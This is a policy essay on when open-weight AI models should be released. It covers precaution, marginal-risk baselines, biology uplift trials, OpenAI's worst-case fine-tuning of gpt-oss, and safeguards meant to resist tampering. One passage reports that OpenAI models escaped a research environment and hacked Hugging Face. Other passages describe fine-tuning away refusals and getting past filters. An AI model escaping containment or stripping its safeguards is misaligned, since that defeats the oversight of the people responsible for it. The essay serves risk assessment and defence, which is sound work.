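The precautionary principle, which is influential in environmental law, has weaker and stronger versions. The UN's Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. For open weights, that would let a government act before it had proof of harm, but would not require it to. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A developer would then have to show that its model was safe enough before publishing it. Supporters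 of this version can argue that the developer knows the model best, profits from the release and can publish later if the fears prove unfounded, while the public can't undo a mistaken release.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes both declarations and rejects the strong version because it gives no guidance. Every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risk forbids everything. A government that blocks an open-weight model might leave a hospital without a tool that would have saved lives, or a security team without one that would have stopped an attack. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some risks. They feel losses more strongly than forgone gains and tend to fear new technologies more than familiar dangers. Companies can also exploit the principle. Sunstein's example is European farmers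 who appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors who grew genetically modified crops.

Sunstein accepts paying for protection against an unlikely disaster, as people do when they buy smoke alarms. His later article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), proposes a narrower principle for irreversible harms. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should preserve the option to prevent it later. This principle turns Arrow and Fisher's reasoning into a rule, and temporarily withholding a model's weights would be one way to apply it. Regulators still have to ask whether preserving the option is worth the sacrifice.

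Supporters of openness put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way, and only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. The commentary reasons that people would not accept limits on speech, electricity or the web because of unproven risks, and that AI has just as many uses. It adds that other parties can also prevent harm. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

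The commentary also argues that precaution burdens open developers more than closed ones, because a developer that has published its weights cannot comply with licensing or liability rules by monitoring customers, as a company that controls its model can. Cautious rules could therefore leave everyone renting AI from a few firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". To show what would be lost, it cites more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

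Part of this case is out of date. In August 2025, AI Frontiers said the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, OpenAI judged that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on the AI Frontiers claim, but demanding strong evidence before any restriction is easier when the possible harm is small.

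The imperfect test in the worked example shows how a very demanding standard of proof can lead to bad decisions, whether the developer must prove safety or the government must prove danger. In the second year, the remaining benefit of publishing is 10 units and the possible harm is 100, so the developer should publish only if the chance of danger is below 10%. If the test has cleared the model, that chance is about 4% and publishing is worth about 6 units, but a developer that must prove safety might still not be allowed to publish. If the test has flagged the model, the chance of danger is about 59%. A government that needed to be 90% sure before acting would have to allow the release, at an expected loss of about 49 units. The standard of proof should depend on the stakes and be stricter for a model that might help start a pandemic than for one that might write convincing spam.

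### The dispute of July 2026

The question became urgent in Washington after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. US officials had already considered several ways to restrict Chinese models, including a rule requiring American companies that hosted them to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that colleagues who feared for innovation had stopped these plans. On July 24, Microsoft and its allies published a letter defending open weights. It had 235 signers by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

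The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they dispute that closed models are the safe alternative. They argue that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that if a few companies supply everyone, one breach can affect many people. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund shared datasets, evaluation tools and computing power for researchers.

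The July break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this argument. Kahn reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. Keeping the models' weights private did not prevent the accident, but it let OpenAI pause some of its training and add controls afterwards, which it could not have done to copies on other people's machines.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He proposed instead mandatory testing of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for less capable models. He argued that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be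 decided in advance". Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called a regulator of this kind "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their long queues. He predicts that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers, free of such rules, moved ahead. Kahn replies that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more federal regulation than a leading AI company, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but it doesn't address approval delays. The length of the delay matters, because the test in the worked example was worth having if it took three months but not if it took a year.

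Sacks accuses Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to favour rules that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. The two sides are closer on testing than this dispute over motives suggests. The letter's signers praise rigorous evaluation, and AI Frontiers would, if necessary, accept a requirement to get a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document the reasons for the decision.

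Amodei, AI Frontiers and the signers have not agreed on what should happen after an ambiguous result. Amodei's statement sets no pass mark and no default. AI Frontiers wants the developer to weigh the findings and then, presumably, publish. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a successful test attack counts as a demonstration, they and Amodei could support the same trigger. If someone must first suffer the harm, the trigger comes too late to stop the release of the model that caused it.

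### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Much of the dispute is over whether wide access to a capable model helps defenders more than attackers. If it does, waiting leaves people less safe, and whoever wants to delay a release should have to justify it. If it helps attackers more, the reverse is true. The signers assume it helps defenders more, and Amodei disputes this. In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* called AI's effect on the balance between cyberattackers and defenders "unclear", as AI Frontiers notes, and used the same word for AI's real-world impact on people trying to make pandemic pathogens.

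In cybersecurity, the signers have a good argument for giving defenders models as capable as the attackers'. Both sides look for the same flaws, and a defender who finds one first can repair it. But this does not show that the weights must be public, because a closed developer can give trusted defenders early access and keep attackers out. Filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators, though, which suggests that such access may fail in practice.

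The signers also rely on the history of open-source software, where many people examine the code and fix its flaws. The comparison works less well for misuse, because the owner of a flawed web server wants the repaired version, while an attacker wants the model that still helps with an attack. Outside researchers can find the problem and design a better safeguard, which may well make the next model safer, but the old one remains just as useful to the attacker.

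Biology is a harder case for the signers, whose letter gives cybersecurity as its only example of defence. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine production, to show how slow defence against an engineered virus would be even in the best case. Millions of people would have to receive a vaccine, while an attacker might need to succeed only once. His argument is weaker if the materials for such a weapon are not easy to get. AI Frontiers mentions companies that make synthetic DNA to order as one place to stop an attacker, and a government could tighten controls there without restricting the model.

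A short delay in release may do more to reduce cybersecurity risks than biological ones. In six months, software companies might find and repair many of the flaws that a new model could exploit, so a delay could be worthwhile even if it produces no new evidence about the model. Six months would do much less to prepare a country for an engineered virus, so a delay over biological risks has to bring better evidence about what the model can do or last long enough for people to build defences.

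Amodei wants testing before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain, but it can answer only part of that question. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, and perhaps how many flaws it finds for a defender, but not how quickly hospitals and water companies will install the repairs or how soon a vaccine would reach most of the population. Those speeds depend on institutions, so governments can measure them without waiting for a new model.

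## Added risk compared with what?

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes testing the company's first open-weight model on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam answered 61% correctly. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reports that 31% is already above the median expert biologist's score. GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 60.7%, and all 12 of the other open-weight models that Reflection AI tested also scored above the median expert. Publishing the weights looks reckless when Beam is compared with experts, but the company judged its contribution to biological weapons risk "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" and released it.

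Both comparisons are accurate, but they support opposite decisions, so whoever writes a trigger has to specify what a new model's results will be compared with.

### The six steps

The idea of judging a release by its marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Marginal risk here means the risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models add beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already make possible. The paper's six-step method for assessing it adapts threat modelling from computer security. The table applies the method to one threat, the use of AI to find exploitable flaws in software, and gives the paper's answers from early 2024.

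| Step | Question | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open-weight models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own searches |
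| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open-weight models add? | No known case of successful malicious use; closed providers may also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, by using the same models on systems they know better than attackers do |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make this wrong? | Defenders might lose their lead in tools or fail to invest, or better models might upset the balance |

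Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that the marginal risk was low is now out of date, because by July 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. An analyst would have to redo at least the last three steps.

The same method led to a different conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make them, but open-weight image models let users with no skill produce pictures of a specific person, and there were already known victims. Kapoor and colleagues called this marginal risk considerable, but doubted that restricting the models would help, since many already ran on a phone or laptop. They preferred to target the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

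They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged those six insufficient to show that open weights had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. This helps explain why researchers had been talking past each other. One group would report that a model gave accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and another would reply that the information was already on the internet. However, an incomplete analysis is not evidence that the marginal risk is low.

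Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits or to account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it covers only dangers that someone has already identified.

### One release, three baselines

Suppose testers ask novices to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. With a new model's help, 30% succeed. The developer has promised to withhold the weights if the model raises the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. All the numbers here are invented.

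| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 25 points | Withhold |
| Best closed model, if its safeguards hold | 8% | 22 points | Withhold |
| Best closed model, if users get past its safeguards | 35% | None | Publish |
| Strongest model already downloadable | 28% | 2 points | Publish |

The closed model appears twice because its value as a baseline depends on its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) supports their caution. In that study, novices used a set of mostly closed models from 2025, and 89.6% reported no difficulty with the safeguards. A developer could argue that publishing weights adds little risk if this is still true of today's closed models, but the same release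 adds more if providers have since improved their safeguards.

Each baseline suits a different decision. A developer about to publish a model should compare it with the strongest one people can already download, because withholding the new model leaves the old one in circulation. A developer choosing between a hosted service and published weights needs to know how well its own safeguards would work on the hosted version. A government deciding whether to tighten controls on the sale of synthetic DNA should compare AI with web search, which shows how much risk AI has added in total.

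Comparing only two models' capabilities can also miss part of the added risk. Thinking Machines Lab considers it "important but not sufficient" that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities available. Before releasing Inkling, it also asked whether the model's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. In the example above, the new model raises the success rate only from 28% to 30%. But if it runs on a laptop while the old one needs a rack of expensive processors, twice as many people might try, and the expected number of successes would then more than double.

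### What the experiments on people have found

Uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without a model. Early results in biology were reassuring. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues list the main ones in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between those with a chatbot and those with only the internet. OpenAI studied 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4, and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both studies appeared in 2024 and tested 2023 models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

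By 2025 the evidence was more worrying. In a small trial with eight to ten people in each condition, Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger study, in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others also had several leading models from 2025. Average accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a little more than a threefold increase. The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2%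 for experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

In the physical laboratory, however, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between novices with models and those with only the internet in completing a core sequence of tasks. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups for eight weeks. The tasks together imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. People with models did get further through the intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models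 made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Few people in either group finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling in the odds of success, and it doesn't show that the models were useless. It does suggest that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the two studies, and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

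The largest study is by Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or a pre-release AI model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The team had defined "material" uplift in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and the least uplift for biological ones. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds after more safety training and an update to the content filters, but a developer publishing the weights could not have relied on the filters.

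A trigger requires a definition fixed in advance, and few earlier studies had fixed one. But the 10% rule is lenient where success is rare. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a model that raised the estimated chance of a successful attack from 5% to 14% would nearly triple it, yet this nine-point increase would not count as material uplift.

These results are also getting old, since the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues used models from 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone averaged 41% on the pathogen test. On the July 2026 version of that test, the weakest of Reflection AI's 13 open-weight models scored 48%. The versions may differ in difficulty, but the earlier studies could well understate what a novice can now do with a downloaded model.

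All these studies compared AI with no AI, so none measured what one more open-weight model would add to the existing ones, which is a more basic problem for release decisions. Reflection AI tried to measure this with 20 people, none with a scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

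Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros are consistent with that, but ten people per model is too few to rule out that a model substantially helps one user in 20. One Kimi user did make a lot of progress, but the trial couldn't show how much of that user's progress was due to the model because it had no group working without AI. The company treats the trial as only one piece of evidence and acknowledges that its results are not statistically significant.

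A bigger trial would help only up to a point. Suppose 17% of novices succeed with the best existing open-weight model and 18.7% succeed with a new one, a relative increase of 10%. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Small increases add up

Small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if every developer follows its rule. Suppose each new open-weight model adds 10% to the risk from the strongest existing one, and each developer judges its own addition immaterial. After eight releases, the risk is 1.1^8, or about 2.14, times what it was at the start. Beam is now part of the baseline for the next developer to publish, and other developers also judge new models against existing ones, as DeepSeek does with its reference models.

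The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) build on the warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published in November. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative growth in capability has changed the right threshold for release.

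Supporters of the marginal approach can point out that the arithmetic assumes defences do not improve. If software companies, health agencies and DNA suppliers together cut the risk by about 9% between one release and the next, the total risk stays the same. That is possible in some fields, but a developer that compares its model only with the previous one never has to check whether it is happening. The developer of the eighth model can also correctly say that withholding it would not remove the other seven. The remedy therefore has to cover a whole series of releases.

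A regulator could freeze the baseline at a fixed date. For example, it might compare every new model with the strongest open-weight model available on January 1, 2026, and allow up to 50% more risk. If each release carried 10% more risk than the one before, the fourth would reach 146% of the original risk and pass, while the fifth would reach 161% and fail. But if a developer not covered by the rule published the fifth model anyway, the rule would still prevent everyone else from publishing equivalent models, even though these would add almost no risk. The regulator could move the date forward, but doing so after every such release would return it to a moving baseline.

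A cumulative cap would instead count the risk added by every release against a single total. It could catch combined risks that a frozen baseline misses. For example, one model might be slightly better at virology and another small enough to run on a laptop. Neither might be far above the old baseline, but together they could help many more people make a weapon. However, somebody would have to track the total across companies and countries, using risk estimates that are still poor. Early releases could also use up the cap and leave no room for a later model with much greater benefits.

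The remaining option is an absolute limit, which depends on what a model can do rather than how it compares with others. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report on Chinese AI systems, argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens American security whether or not an American system is better. It also argues that policy based on rankings encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. CNAS is concerned with the gap between two countries, but its reasoning also applies to successive open-weight releases, because a series of small improvements can carry models past a dangerous level even if no single one looks large.

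An absolute limit is most useful before any open-weight model has reached it. After that, withholding the next model prevents little harm, and the limit should lead to another response, such as stricter checks on DNA orders. The two kinds of test work better together because the relative test shows whether withholding a particular model would prevent much harm, while the absolute test shows when the total risk is high enough to need a response.

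### Matching scrutiny to the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues combine the two in their framework. They scale the amount of scrutiny to an open-weight model's position relative to the best closed models:

- A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- A model that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
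- A model well below them needs only simplified testing and self-governance by developers and the open-source community.

Red lines apply as well. If a model crosses one, for example in biology or hacking, the developer should suspend or postpone the release.

Scaling the scrutiny in this way spares small developers the cost of a full audit for models that are unlikely to add much risk, and concentrates scarce experts on the few that might. But Tse and colleagues set no figure for "well below", and the best closed models keep improving. For example, closed models might gain a dangerous hacking skill one January and an open-weight model might gain it the next. By then the closed models may be so far ahead that the open-weight one qualifies for simplified testing, even though it has the skill that alarmed people a year earlier and its users can remove any safeguards. The red line should still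 stop the release, but only if the simplified tests are good enough to show that the model has crossed it.

The framework also has "delta evaluation triggers", which define when earlier test results no longer count. A developer should retest the affected parts after any material change in the training data, the training methods used after the main run, the model's architecture, its ability to use tools and act as an agent, or the form of release. The form of release matters most here, because a developer that has tested a model as a hosted service cannot simply reuse the results when it decides to publish the weights.

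All of these triggers respond to something the developer does. But a finding about marginal risk can also go out of date without any change to the model, if a rival publishes a stronger one or suppliers relax their checks on DNA orders. The periodic reviews are meant to catch such changes, but the framework does not specify how often to hold them. A rule could require a review every six months and whenever a new model outscores all other open-weight models on a test of dangerous capabilities.

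## Can tests show what a model could do once anyone can modify it?

A model's test score can vary greatly depending on how the developer prepares it for the test. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI gave it long-form questions about creating biological threats. The version meant for release scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so that score didn't measure its knowledge. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored above 20%, the company's rough estimate for human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both results.

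Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, sometimes by accident while fine-tuning it on harmless documents. A developer can publish content filters with the weights, but users can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A test of the model as released therefore mostly shows how it will behave for people who don't modify it.

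Wallace and colleagues instead used worst-case fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model further before release to estimate the most harm a capable misuser could do with it.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The study assumed that the person misusing the model had machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing. This person could substantially improve an existing model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

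For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it a mixture of public and private biology problems. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model insert mistakes into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver typically breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

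They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The human scores in the table come mostly from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

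| Test | Human score | gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts, approximate) | Above | Lower |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point higher |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below | Lower |
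| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Lower |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Within the original model's margin of error | Three points lower |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | 0% | Same |

The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, but usually not by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on obscure laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on published procedures. Its lead was statistically significant only on unpublished procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach High capability and that publishing it might add a little to open models' biological capabilities without significantly advancing them, and it released the weights.

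The study supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. OpenAI made gpt-oss as dangerous as it could but didn't fine-tune the rival models, which a misuser could still have improved, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But to show that gpt-oss stayed below High, OpenAI had to get nearly as much out of it as anyone could, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the software they built around the model was basic. They also didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

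In the hacking tests, the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. A misuser with better supporting software might fix some of these problems without teaching the model anything about hacking. Repeated attempts would also help, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of open-source code for flaws, but on a live system hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

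The study's assumptions about who might misuse the model also left out some people with more resources. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes its own version. With open weights, a single such group can make its retrained version available to everyone, so a test that assumes a modest budget may underestimate what even a misuser with little money will eventually be able to use.

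### What the outside reviewers could check

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should publish the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One was to recheck the test on published laboratory procedures, since an early version of the test had overstated the models' scores. That test mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using.

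METR also asked what results would make a model count as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, but not how close the model came to those thresholds. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models, or at least show any changes to outside reviewers before testing begins.

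### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If worst-case fine-tuning reveals too much capability, a developer can withhold the weights or try to build a model that is harder to misuse. Most earlier attempts to build such a model added safeguards after the main training, and further training could undo them within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

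O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second program late in training to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

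They then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier safeguards had. This is an advance, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

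Their attack was also much smaller than the one OpenAI assumed. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. OpenAI assumed a misuser with at least $1 million, enough to buy more than 7,000 times as much computing. The experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models would also withstand that misuser.

A model trained on filtered data can still use the dangerous facts it never learned if someone supplies a document containing them. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made models worse at using such documents. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The harm may be limited when the documents are easy to find, because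 the attacker could read them without a model.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without the same cuts. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain the weaker result, and complain that developers rarely publish how much they remove. They also say filtering seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for simple behaviour such as writing abuse. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter that hindered attackers might also make the model useless to defenders.

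### Removable modules and active suppression

With filtering, a developer must train a separate model for every combination of permitted subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, developed at the company AE Studio with two Anthropic researchers. The method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and steers most of what the model learns about that subject into it. A developer could then delete the virology module before publishing the weights but keep it in a hosted version for approved laboratories.

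The tests covered modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and a single training run replaced five. The method did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. An ordinary model matched the modular model on the deleted subjects after 60% of its training, and matched the filtered model after 85%. The modular model had therefore learned less about those subjects than the filtered model, but it had still learned a lot.

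In July 2026, Dario Amodei's statement for Anthropic called this work a promising way to make open-weight models safer. So far, Roland and colleagues have tried only a small attack, using about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect larger attacks to recover some of the missing ability. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

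Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter out documents on a subject, then periodically use some of them to train the model to predict such text worse. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting such text. A model protected only by filtering needed 0.10 million, so the added training meant an attacker would need about 20 times as much text. Even so, 2 million tokens is only about 15 to 20 books.

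| Study | Largest model attacked | Size of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | About 300 million tokens | Filtered models still resisted |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | About as resistant as filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Caught up with an unfiltered model |

The first and third studies' results on filtering are hard to compare because the teams used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of success. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's failed after 100,000. But O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about dangerous biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted medical text, which a model can probably improve at partly by picking up the style.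 A rule that requires a safeguard to survive a certain number of tokens would therefore mean little unless it also specified the data, the test and the score that counts as failure.

All these models are also far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters. Both 2026 studies found that resistance grew with model size, but none of these studies tested whether that continues in models large enough to be dangerous. For now, a developer could reasonably use such safeguards to make misuse harder, but it should still fine-tune the protected model as an attacker would and base the release decision on the result.

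### Whose abilities should the test assume?

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Protection can therefore only make misuse harder, and testers need to know whom it has to be too hard for. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the assumed misuser by six attributes:

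- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure, meaning the facilities and equipment for carrying out an attack
- money
- time

Each attribute has several levels, drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Zhang wants developers to choose the levels before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes a result could decide afterwards that the simulated attacker was unrealistically skilled.

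The choice of misuser profile can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a fine-tuned model would help a trained virologist but not a beginner. It would pass if the profile assumes no knowledge of biology, but might fail if the profile assumes a doctorate. OpenAI assumed an unusual misuser, with ample machine-learning resources and the aims of a biology novice. That combination is sensible for open weights because the person who improves a model and the person who misuses it can be strangers.

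A detailed profile can still be wrong. If a developer tested carefully for a lone amateur but overlooked a small company, the precise numbers would give false confidence. Testing several profiles would reduce this risk but take more resources.

Few developers test open-weight models in ways suited to them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation standards that account for the distinct risks of open weights, and compared them with the testing of 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the standards they applied, and most met none. This doesn't show that the other models are dangerous. But if a trigger had required test results that met these standards, most of these families would have had none, and whether they could be released would have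 depended on the rule's default for missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open research problems, covering training data, training methods, tampering tests, staged release and tracking models after release. One concerns abilities that nobody deliberately taught the model. A model may piece together dangerous knowledge from individually harmless documents, so even a perfect filter for dangerous documents might not remove all the danger. Testers therefore cannot clear a model just by inspecting its training data.

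### From a test score to a threshold

Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but if they fail, they have shown only that their methods did not work with the budget they had. Results like OpenAI's are therefore lower bounds on capability, and the model card describes its hacking scores this way. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, according to Zhang, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

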